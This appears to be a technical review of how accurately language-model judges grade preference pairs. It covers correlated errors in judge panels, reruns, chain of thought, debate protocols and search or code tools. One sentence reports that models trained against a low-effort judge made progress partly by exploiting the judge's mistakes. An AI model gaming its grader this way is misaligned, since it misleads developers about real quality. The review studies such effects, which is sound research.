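If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in his jury theorem, published in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time, so nine independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. If nine judges who are each right 70% of the time always vote identically, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and the eight extra calls add no accuracy.

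Reruns of a judge are not independent if it tends to fail on the same pairs. A judge with 70% accuracy gains a great deal from reruns if it has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, but gains nothing if it is always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. Most judges presumably fall somewhere in between, and for them voting can make some verdicts worse. On a pair where the judge is right in only 30% of reruns, a majority vote over nine reruns lowers the chance of a right verdict to 10%.

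A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always err together. The average of n correlated votes is as noisy as the average of n_eff independent ones. With r = 0.5, nine votes are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent votes, and adding more judges can't raise n_eff above 1/r = 2.

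The formula describes noise but doesn't determine the majority's accuracy. For example, suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of r = 0.5. If they all copy one verdict on half the pairs and vote independently on the rest, the majority is right 80% of the time. If the correlation instead arises because some pairs are easy for all of them and others are hard for all of them, the majority can be right only about 72% of the time.

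*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) applied it to panels of 32 judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product labels for online shops. The correlations in the table for Li, Yu and Li are the values the formula implies.

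| Study | Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 | 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Three sets of language-inference questions | 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Whether a comment is toxic | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

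The RewardBench result is the most relevant to preference data. Kohli's panel was right on 92.7% of the pairs, but independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge scored 95.5%, so combining its votes with those of weaker judges lowered accuracy. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy did not change the panel's score. Picking the best judge, however, requires some labelled items to test on.

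Chain of thought didn't make the judges more independent. On the sentence task, it raised the correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 of the 1,000 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Models from different companies still share many errors, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Errors coincided more among more accurate models, even across companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open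 models assess the same true and false claims. With one way of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, correlations were 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them.

Other measurements are more encouraging. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that the errors of three frontier models overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding work. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members despite having only 2.6 effective votes. When Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models in panels of five and seven with weaker ones that made different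 mistakes, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Mistakes in the reference labels also raise the measured correlation, because every accurate judge disagrees with the same wrong label. This may explain some of the apparent herding on ambiguous items, so the true correlations could be lower than those in the table. Still, the measured correlations are far above what independent judges would produce, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no jury that reliably beat its most accurate member on any of seven sets of graded work.

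Running the same judge several times averages out the randomness in its output but doesn't correct errors it makes consistently. Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit from three to five votes, with larger gains on coding work than on research reports. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run. But in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, using three identical calls changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

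Debate can reduce whatever independence the judges had. *SLMJury* tested small models as judges and found that when they disagreed at first, the correct one changed its answer to match the others in 35 to 40% of cases. A vote taken before the discussion would have counted the correct judge's original answer.

### New facts and further computation

Rereading a text adds no facts to it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this formally with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M any summaries or messages that models produce from C. Then

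I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. It follows that the best possible reader of M can't make fewer errors than the best possible reader of C.

Suppose the two responses in a pair differ only in a date, and neither the prompt nor the model's training settles which date is right. A single-prompt judge scores 50%, and so do nine votes or a debate. If the judge can run a search that finds the right date for 80% of such pairs, a wrong one for 5% and nothing for the rest, it scores 87.5% by following what it finds and guessing otherwise. On pairs where the judge already knew the date 95% of the time, following the same search blindly would lower its accuracy.

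The weak point of the argument is its "best possible reader", who has unlimited computing power. A ten-page proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is valid, but a model that skims it may miss the false step on page seven. Checking it line by line adds no information in the theorem's sense but can still change the verdict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply in general terms by defining a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase it. Mathematicians do something similar when they derive new results from axioms. The paper is about choosing training data, so it supports the point about grading only by analogy.

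Running code falls between the two cases. A perfect reader who knew the rules of the programming language could tell from a sorting program's code whether it crashes on an empty list, without running it. For a real judge, running the program replaces long, error-prone reasoning with a reliable result. If the program reads a database that the judge can't see, running it also supplies new facts.

Tran and Kiela say that, even without tools, several calls could beat one if they use more computation or if the single call makes poor use of a long or cluttered context. They compared one call with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts, giving each the same allowance of reasoning tokens. The single call was best or statistically tied for best at every allowance except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. *PACE* (2026) adds that the theorem's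 limit doesn't apply when agents use external tools, run code or work on separate parts of the material.

Long contexts cause trouble for judges. Peng and colleagues asked models to check several criteria in one call instead of one at a time. Combining the criteria made little difference on research reports of about 7,000 tokens. But on records of coding work averaging 49,000 tokens, every model tested did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Splitting the criteria across separate calls can therefore help even when those calls add no new information.

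### Predictions that experiments can test

1. If researchers apply one procedure to judges of different strength, the gain should shrink as starting accuracy rises, and it may become a loss. A clear gain for a 95% judge would mean that the procedure almost never overturns right verdicts. Counting the changed verdicts in both directions would confirm it.

2. In a long chain without later checks, removing a step should often leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. If accuracy falls, the step was contributing more than the errors it introduced.

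3. Reruns of one judge should bring most of their benefit within about five votes. A panel of different models should beat its average member more reliably than its best one. If a debate beats a vote with the same models and the same budget, the exchange of arguments is doing something that averaging can't.

4. Search should help most on pairs whose labels depend on a fact that the judge doesn't know. It should help little on matters of taste, and it could do harm where the judge was already nearly always right.

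5. Extra steps without tools should help more with proofs, code and very long material than with obscure facts. On shorter material, a single call with the same allowance for reasoning should do about as well.

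## Experiments that add steps but no new evidence

Many evaluation protocols add steps without giving the model new information. The model receives the same request and two responses as it would in a single prompt, and the extra steps only have it explain its judgment, write criteria or debate with copies of itself. Such a protocol can still raise accuracy if, with a single prompt, the model makes poor use of its input or what it learned in training.

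### Fifteen protocols on 25 models

ReIFE (Liu et al.) tested all 375 combinations of 25 open models and 15 protocols on four sets of human-labelled response pairs. Two sets come from LLMBar: 100 ordinary pairs and 319 adversarial ones, in which the response that ignores the instruction often looks more attractive. The other two are 200 pairs from MT-Bench and 411 from InstruSum, where the task is to summarise an article to a specific requirement. Accuracies are averaged over both orders of the two responses.

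The base prompt is a direct request to pick the better response, with some warnings against common biases. PrePair was the most accurate protocol on average. The model analyses each response separately, then reads both analyses and compares the responses. This table gives average accuracy over the 25 models, in percent, for 11 of the 15 protocols.

| Protocol | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
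|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrePair | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Reference answer by GPT-4o | 76.7 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Own criteria and own reference answer | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| Vote across five protocols | 76.3 | 55.9 | 70.9 | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| Nine votes with chain of thought | 74.9 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Base prompt | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
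| Chain of thought | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| One call per aspect | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| Debate, one round | 68.0 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| All aspects in one call | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

Of the 14 alternatives to the base prompt, seven were significantly better on average, six were significantly worse, and one, the nine votes, came out level. The best, PrePair, improved on the base prompt by only 1.7 points, and nearly all of that came from the adversarial pairs, where it gained 8.3 points. On the summaries in InstruSum, it scored 2.2 points lower than the base prompt, which was also the cheapest to run.

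PrePair probably helps on adversarial pairs because the model measures each response only against the instruction, so a lively tone in one can't make the other look dull. Criteria can help in a similar way. In one of the paper's examples, the request is to find the most common word in a sentence where "from", "a" and "perspective" each appear twice. One response lists those three words, and the other gives "humans" as the answer in a complete, confident sentence. The model's own list of criteria includes whether there can be more than one most common word, which makes the confident response harder to accept.

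Splitting by aspect had the opposite effect. With one call per aspect, accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 42.3%, well below chance, so the models were systematically choosing the wrong response. An attractive response that ignores the instruction can still score well on aspects such as fluency and diversity. Yet the same protocol was the best of all on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people liked. It seems to have pushed verdicts towards general appeal, so whether it helps depends on what the labels measure.

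Debate averaged almost four points below the base prompt, and a second round made no difference. Debate also did worse than nine independent votes. The reference answers from GPT-4o are a borderline case for this comparison, since an answer from a stronger model adds new information, but they beat the combination of self-written criteria and a self-written reference by only 0.1 points.

### Which models gain, and from what

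PrePair's lead comes from the weaker models. When Liu and colleagues compared the ten strongest models with the ten weakest, PrePair was clearly the best protocol for the weak group, while writing criteria and a reference answer worked better for the strong group. The best score with any single model was also higher for criteria and reference (86.9%) than for PrePair (85.8%) or the base prompt (84.8%).

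Weak models often write wrong reference answers, but PrePair doesn't require the model to solve anything. It protects against favoring a response because it looks attractive, a mistake weak models make far more often than strong ones. With the base prompt, accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 83.1% for Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the 25 models, and 32.4% for the older Llama 2 70B.

Weaker models also gained more overall. The best protocol improved Mistral 7B by 9.4 points on average and Llama 3.1 405B by 3.2, and starting accuracy correlated with gain at −0.46 across all 25 models. Liu and colleagues suggest that a complicated protocol's structure helps less capable models overcome their biases and limitations.

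Part of the pattern follows from how many errors each model started with. Mistral 7B started with 40.2% of its verdicts wrong and Llama 3.1 405B with 15.5%, and each model's gain equals between a fifth and a quarter of its errors. These gains fit a constant correction rate, as in the formula for corrections and new errors, but other models fit it less well. Llama 2 13B, for example, started with 42.8% wrong and gained only 3.4 points.

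These figures also reflect a selection effect, because for each model and dataset they use whichever of the 14 alternatives scored best on the test pairs themselves. Picking the highest of 14 noisy scores produces an apparent gain even if no protocol helps. Averaged over all 15 protocols, Mistral 7B scored 60.2%, against 59.8% for the base prompt, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.2%, against 84.5%. A developer who picked a protocol at random would therefore have gained almost nothing on average with either model. To get the larger gains, the developer would need one set of labelled pairs to choose the protocol and another to check the choice.

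All 25 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Liu and colleagues also tested o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but only with the base prompt, where it scored 85.3% to GPT-4o's 85.7%. They used only one wording for each protocol, so some of the gaps may reflect the wording more than the steps. Newer work suggests that weaker judges are still more sensitive to changes of prompt, as Peng and colleagues found in their 2026 tests of rubric checking.

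### Explaining before scoring

The 0.6-point loss from chain of thought in ReIFE is small but surprising, because writing out the reasoning helps models solve many kinds of problems. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the way researchers read a judge's score could cause such a loss.

The usual method takes the score that the judge is most likely to output. G-Eval instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which can separate two responses that would otherwise tie.

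Writing an explanation first can undo this advantage. Once the judge has written that a response is "solid, with minor gaps", nearly all the probability may fall on a single score, such as 7 out of 9. If that happens with both responses, the averages are tied as well, and the output no longer reflects any doubt about one of them. Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing when GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time. The standard deviation of its scores, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

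They tested four judges on RewardBench and on the MT-Bench pairs where the human voters were unanimous. Using the average instead of the most likely score improved accuracy in 92 of 120 comparisons. With the average, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 comparisons that used scores. These are the RewardBench results, in percent, for two of the judges scoring one response at a time:

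| Judge | Score used | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | Average | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most likely | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average | 72.7 | 79.3 |

Averaging helps almost entirely by breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the average picked the right response 72% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, of the total 4.0-point gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, which tied on 35% of the pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. Averaging needs no additional calls if the model's provider makes the probabilities available, because they come with the first call.

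The result does not extend to every kind of verdict. When the judges had to name the better of two responses instead of scoring them, the three small models were usually less accurate without the explanation. The accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, however, was slightly more accurate on RewardBench when it named the winner without explaining first. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts demands more of a model, so a small one gains more from the reasoning than it loses in spread.

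Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two open models check answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics. The models wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. A mistaken critique can mislead the verdict only if it is written first. But putting the verdict first also made the judges more lenient, so they recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but missed more of those it failed. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with doctors or scientists.

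### Reasoning that models learn in training

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* seems to contradict all this. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used small Qwen 3 models, which can answer at once or "think" at length first. They switched thinking on or off while keeping the prompt the same, and tested each RewardBench pair in both orders. They also tried to improve the version without thinking, using methods that need less computation than thinking does. The table below shows the 4B model's accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, and the last column gives computation relative to the plain prompt.

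| Judge | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three runs combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven sample judgments in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking switched on | 89.7% | 1.8 |

This comes close to a matched-budget test. Thinking added 10.5 points for less than twice the computation, while running the plain judge three times cost more and added less than one point. (The figure for the reference answer presumably leaves out the cost of running Claude.)

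The gain from thinking varied widely by type of prompt. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat, but by only one percentage point on easy chat. On safety prompts, accuracy was 95.3% with a written rubric but only 87.7% with thinking. Safety labels depend on someone else's policy about what to refuse, which a model can't work out by thinking harder. The smallest model, with 0.6B parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with thinking on.

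Thinking also made the 4B judge harder to distract. When another model padded the worse response with extra words, the judge kept its verdict 83.5% of the time with thinking and 73.9% without. The averages over several such tests were about 91% and 85%.

The two 2025 studies tested different kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues used ordinary chat models as judges and prompted them to write a brief explanation. Qwen 3 learned to reason during training, and models of this type usually learn this on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A model that has learned to test its own intermediate steps is more likely to find an error in someone else's than a model that is justifying a first impression.

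The two studies also differ in how the verdict was read. Jayarao and colleagues asked for the better response and took the one verdict that the model gave, so there was no spread of scores to lose. Most of the contradiction goes away when we look only at that format in the results of Wang and colleagues. When the judges named a winner and the researchers took the single most likely verdict, an explanation raised RewardBench accuracy from 58.9% to 68.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.8% to 56.3% for Mistral 7B, though GPT-4o still lost 1.3 points. In both studies, then, reasoning helped small models that named a winner, and the clearest evidence against it concerns brief explanations followed by averaged scores.

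*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the on-off comparison with Qwen 3 models of up to 8B parameters and added JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning again helped most with mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made verdicts worse. In the individual cases examined, reasoning helped when the verdict required checking steps, changed nothing when the better response was obvious, and hurt when the model brought in considerations irrelevant to the request. Larger models gained less from choosing correctly whether to use reasoning for each pair, because they were already right more often without it.

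Mathematics gave a different result in *SLMJury*, a 2026 study of 16 small judges. Thirteen of them could either answer within ten tokens or reason for up to 8,192, and eight of those were more accurate on mathematics with the ten-token limit. The mathematics task was easier, though, because the judges received the correct answer along with the student's solution and only had to decide whether the two matched. The short prompt also told them to look only at the final answer. Longer reasoning gave them more chances to reject an obvious match. On general questions, eight of the 13 were more accurate with reasoning. The largest difference was on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

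A judge's reasoning effort can matter even more when developers train a model against its scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B judges trained on the written reasoning of a stronger judge, which was set to low, medium or high effort. Models trained against the low-effort judge reached high scores sooner, but more of their progress came from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The high-effort judge produced the strongest models.

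### ChatEval's gain, counted in questions

When a judge reasons within one call, its verdict rests on a single line of argument. Debate is supposed to supply the objections missing from that argument. Probably the best-known example is ChatEval, in which copies of one model take different roles and discuss two responses. Chan and colleagues reported that it agreed with people more often than a single-prompt judge did.

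The main test has 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. Three annotators labelled each pair, and the majority label is the reference. Debate raised ChatGPT's accuracy as a judge from 53.8% to 60.0%, which is five more correct verdicts out of 80, and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%, which is two more.

Chan and colleagues also report results for FairEval, which uses no debate. One model writes out its evidence several times, and the scores are averaged over both answer orders. FairEval scored 58.7% with ChatGPT and 62.5% with GPT-4, and debate beat it by one question in each case. FairEval is a fairer comparison than a single prompt because it also makes repeated calls, and debate's advantage over it is too small to distinguish from chance.

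The roles seem to matter. When Chan and colleagues gave all the ChatGPT referees the same role description, debate no longer improved much on the single judge. With identical prompts and no randomness in the output, the referees have little to disagree about. But this result doesn't separate the effect of the roles from that of the discussion, since judges with different roles might have done as well by voting independently.

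In a second test, the judges scored replies in 60 conversations, and Chan and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. With GPT-4, the reported improvement of 0.096, or 16.3%, is the difference between ChatEval's 0.684 and the 0.588 of G-Eval, a different method. Chan and colleagues' own single-prompt GPT-4 judge reached 0.658, so debate added only 0.026, or about 4%, to that judge's score. The rest of the reported improvement came from a better single prompt. Yu, in a review of the field, describes the gain as roughly 10 to 16% over single-agent prompting. A comparison with a weak baseline can thus be cited as evidence for debate.

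The results behind the average were also mixed. Debate raised the correlation between GPT-4's naturalness scores and human ratings from 0.532 to 0.630. For groundedness, or how well a reply uses the facts supplied, the correlation fell from 0.774 to 0.722.

### SAMRE and a better single prompt

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) reports much larger gains. One of its two procedures, SAMRE (Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation), resembles a trial. Each response has an advocate, who makes the best case for it even if the other response is better. In each round, the advocates argue, and a judge scores their arguments and tells them what to improve. In the next round, each advocate can answer both the judge's comments and the opponent's last argument.

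The debate stops when the gap between the scores is stable or when it reaches a limit on rounds or tokens. In 58% of cases it stopped by the second round. Five jurors with different personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a technology entrepreneur, then read the transcript and vote. The judge's total score breaks any tie. All the roles run on GPT-4 Turbo. The other procedure, MORE, has three advocates for each response but only one round.

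On MT-Bench, SAMRE agreed with the human labels 86.3% of the time and MORE 85.1%, compared with 72.5% for a single GPT-4 Turbo judge. The gains on two other test sets were about as large. SAMRE used an average of 4,650 tokens per pair, while the single judge used 850.

The researchers tested MORE's components to see where its gain came from. With one juror and no persona, accuracy was 72.5%. Adding four more jurors raised it by 8.8 points to 81.3%, and giving all five jurors personas raised it another 3.8 points to 85.1%. The single juror's accuracy and kappa (0.45) are identical to the plain single judge's. Either that juror read the advocates' arguments and they didn't improve its grading, or the row repeats the plain judge's result and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments. In both cases, the comparison provides no evidence that debate itself helped.

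Five separate votes by the single judge would have used 4,250 tokens, slightly fewer than SAMRE, and would have made a good matched-budget baseline. The gain from voting is also unusually large. Five completely independent judges with 72.5% accuracy would produce a correct majority 86.8% of the time, so a rise to 81.3% implies that the jurors' errors overlapped much less than errors from copies of one model usually do. In ReIFE, nine votes improved on one chain of thought by only 0.6 points.

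The baseline of 72.5% also looks low. Zheng and colleagues' plain GPT-4 judge agreed with experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, excluding ties, and Wang and colleagues got 86.8% from GPT-4o on pairs with unanimous labels, using one short prompt in each answer order. These studies used different subsets and treated ties differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good single prompt could close much of the gap.

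Burleigh (2025), in *Challenging SAMRE*, tested that possibility. An earlier version of the SAMRE paper had reported gains of roughly 6 to 8% without any jurors, and Burleigh suspected that these came from a poor baseline prompt. The prompt required scores from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including how well each answer dealt with its opponent's points, although the answers had no opponents. It also required the model to add up the scores itself and to give an explanation only after the scores.

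Burleigh's replacement clearly separated the question and the two answers, dropped the irrelevant criterion and used a scale from 1 to 10. The model had to write a short analysis for each criterion before scoring it, and ordinary code did the arithmetic. The improved judge ran on each pair as many times as SAMRE had rounds, and its scores were averaged.

The rerun used GPT-4o mini on 300 randomly chosen MT-Bench pairs. In each round of Burleigh's version of SAMRE, each of the two advocates writes a defence in under 80 words, and two further calls give feedback and scores. The debate ends when the same answer leads in two consecutive rounds, or after four rounds, so each pair takes eight to 16 calls.

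| Evaluator | Calls per pair | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the SAMRE paper | 1 | 0.321 | 62.8% |
| SAMRE without jurors | 8 to 16 | 0.369 | 67.0% |
| Improved prompt, averaged runs | 2 to 4 | 0.411 | 68.4% |

SAMRE beat the paper's baseline, as the paper had claimed, but the improved prompt beat SAMRE with a quarter of the calls. On a third measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), the improved prompt scored 0.482, the weak baseline 0.417, and SAMRE 0.401. Burleigh counted ties as losses for the first model when computing this coefficient, which may explain why SAMRE fell below the baseline.

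The experiment can't show which of Burleigh's changes mattered, because the new prompt and the averaging were introduced together. Burleigh set the randomness to zero, so the repeated runs should have been nearly identical, which suggests that the prompt mattered more. Burleigh tested only one base model, a small one, and presented each pair in only one order. The experiment was also small, and the 1.4-point lead over SAMRE in raw agreement amounts to about four of the 300 pairs.

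Burleigh's published code also contains two errors that affect the comparison. The weak prompt includes the word "question" instead of the question's text, so some of SAMRE's lead over that judge may come simply from having the question. The advocates' prompt is also missing their side's earlier arguments, which may have hurt SAMRE's performance. The rerun is therefore better evidence that the choice of baseline can reverse a result than that SAMRE is worse than a single prompt.

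Liu and colleagues give some idea of how much the choice of baseline prompt can matter. With GPT-4o as the base model, their base prompt scored 85.7% across the four datasets, while the prompts from three leaderboards scored between 81.1% and 83.0%. With the 25 open models, AlpacaEval's prompt scored 59.4% and the base prompt 66.2%. A new protocol could therefore beat a published prompt by four to seven points even if its extra steps added nothing. The best baseline prompt also depends on the data. On MT-Bench alone, all three leaderboard prompts beat the base prompt with GPT-4o by more than three points. To credit the steps for a gain, researchers need to put as much effort into the simple judge's prompt as into the complex evaluator's, and to do so for the same kind of data.

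### Debate with newer and different models

Later results for debate have been mixed. Among the systems that Yu reviews, DEBATE, CourtEval and MAJ-EVAL reportedly agreed with people more than single judges did. But *SLMJury* found that when three small judges debated for up to five rounds, accuracy fell in every configuration, whether the judges were different models or copies of one. A simple vote of three judges improved on the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

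*More Debate, Same Evidence* used much stronger debaters, three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They debated whether the evidence supplied with a claim supported it, one as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a subject expert. After two rounds, a fixed rule combined their verdicts, usually by majority. Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. Two of the differences were reliable gains, one was a reliable loss, and three could have been chance.

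The single judge was GPT-5 mini, however, so the panel differed from it in model as well as in using debate. When a reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss. The other reliable gain was only from 48.5% to 50.5%, on a set where half the claims were supported. Both systems labelled almost every claim unsupported, so they did about as well as a coin flip.

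The debaters' second-round responses were mostly close to their first. The panel's verdicts differed from the single judge's largely because the panel applied a different standard of proof. On the dataset with the biggest gain, the panel recognised 18 percentage points more of the supported claims and rejected the others about as well as the single judge did. On another dataset it was stricter than the single judge, catching 10.7 points more of the unsupported claims but missing 6.7 points more of the supported ones. Such a shift helps if it corrects a judge that was too strict or too lenient, but changing the standard in the single judge's prompt could take less compute.

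The first speaker also tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured, and accuracy on a set of scientific claims ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on who went first. Rewriting the sceptic's prompt improved accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in one comparison and 5.0 in a repeat, but 49 of the 120 test items remained wrong under every version of the prompts the researcher tried.

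One result from the same study does favour the exchange of arguments. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, the panel scored 83.6% when the debaters could read the full discussion and 78.8% when they could not see the earlier round. So they made some use of each other's arguments, even though the panel was no better than the single judge on that dataset.

Debate has done better with two different models. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) covers 21 combinations of models making cultural judgments, a different task from grading responses. The two models exchanged feedback once, and a third, Gemma 2 27B, settled any remaining disagreement. In 19 of the 21 settings, both debaters were more accurate after the debate than the single-model baselines, with an average improvement of about 7%, and the final decisions were better in 20. Gemma's own accuracy was 79.2%,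 so it may account for some of the improvement in the final decisions, but the debaters' individual answers improved before it stepped in. Stronger models tended to gain more than weaker ones, the reverse of the pattern in ReIFE. Two models with different training can each have learned facts that the other hasn't, so a debate between them can supply facts as well as objections.

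## Experiments that add search and code execution on preference pairs

Debate among copies of one model may not supply a fact, such as a date, that the model lacks. A web search might find the date, and running a program can show whether it crashes. Findeis and colleagues tested both checks on preference pairs with their Evaluation Agent, the evaluator that fact-checked the two answers about the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

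They compared it with four single-prompt judges. Two used a minimal prompt that asks only for the better text, one on GPT-4o and the other on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two used the prompts of the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard leaderboards, on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o respectively. The Arena-Hard prompt is much more detailed than the minimal one and has the model write its own answer before comparing the responses. They also ran a version of the agent with each judge, using that judge's verdict when no tool seemed useful. The two GPT-4o judges matter most because the agent also ran on GPT-4o.

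### Long factual answers

The factual set has 100 pairs. The researchers made each one, including the Pisa pair, by planting errors in one of two answers from GPT-4o-mini. The labels are slightly uncertain, because the other answer may contain mistakes that nobody noticed. Three human annotators called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they chose a winner, they agreed with the label 77% of the time.

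The minimal GPT-4o judge, which has a short prompt, scored 63% alone and 81% as part of the agent. The Arena-Hard judge, which has a longer prompt, scored 78% alone and 80% as part of the agent. The agent fell back on a judge for only 2.2% of these pairs, and Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs with each judge, so 81% and 80% are practically two measurements of one system. The longer prompt alone gained 15 points over the short one, compared with 18 for the agent.

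How useful the searches look depends heavily on the baseline. Against the minimal judge, they cut the share of wrong verdicts from 37% to 19%. Against Arena-Hard, they cut it from 22% to 20%, a difference of two pairs out of 100 that could easily be due to chance.

The longer prompt probably helps because GPT-4o can already produce many of the relevant facts without search. When it writes its own answer about the tower, it includes the number of storeys, which makes the planted error easier to detect. If so, this set is a fairly weak test of search, which should help most with facts that the judge can't produce on its own.

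Short answers left even less room for improvement. Findeis and colleagues made 400 pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The single-prompt judges already judged nearly all the pairs correctly, and the agent was only slightly better.

### Competition code

The coding set uses 310 competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. The better response in each pair is a correct solution from the collection. For the worse one, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs until one failed.

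The tools raised accuracy here from 38% to 72% with the Arena-Hard judge and from 31% to 71% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. No single-prompt judge scored above 42%, so a better prompt doesn't explain the gain. When both models had tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored within a point of GPT-4o, possibly because running the programs replaces reasoning that the weaker model would get wrong.

The single-prompt judges scored between 26% and 42%, below the 50% expected from a judge that couldn't tell the programs apart, so they chose the wrong program more often than the right one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the models may favour text that resembles their own output. GPT-4 wrote every wrong program and none of the right ones, so a bias towards its style would favour the wrong program in every pair.

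This makes the gain look bigger than it would on a more neutral set. If GPT-4 had written both programs in each pair, a judge that could not tell which was correct would score about 50%, and an agent with 72% accuracy would gain 22 points instead of 34. That would still be more than the tools added to the Arena-Hard judge on any other set.

The agent still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. The code interpreter has to write its own tests, and a competition program may fail only on unusual or very large inputs that those tests don't include.

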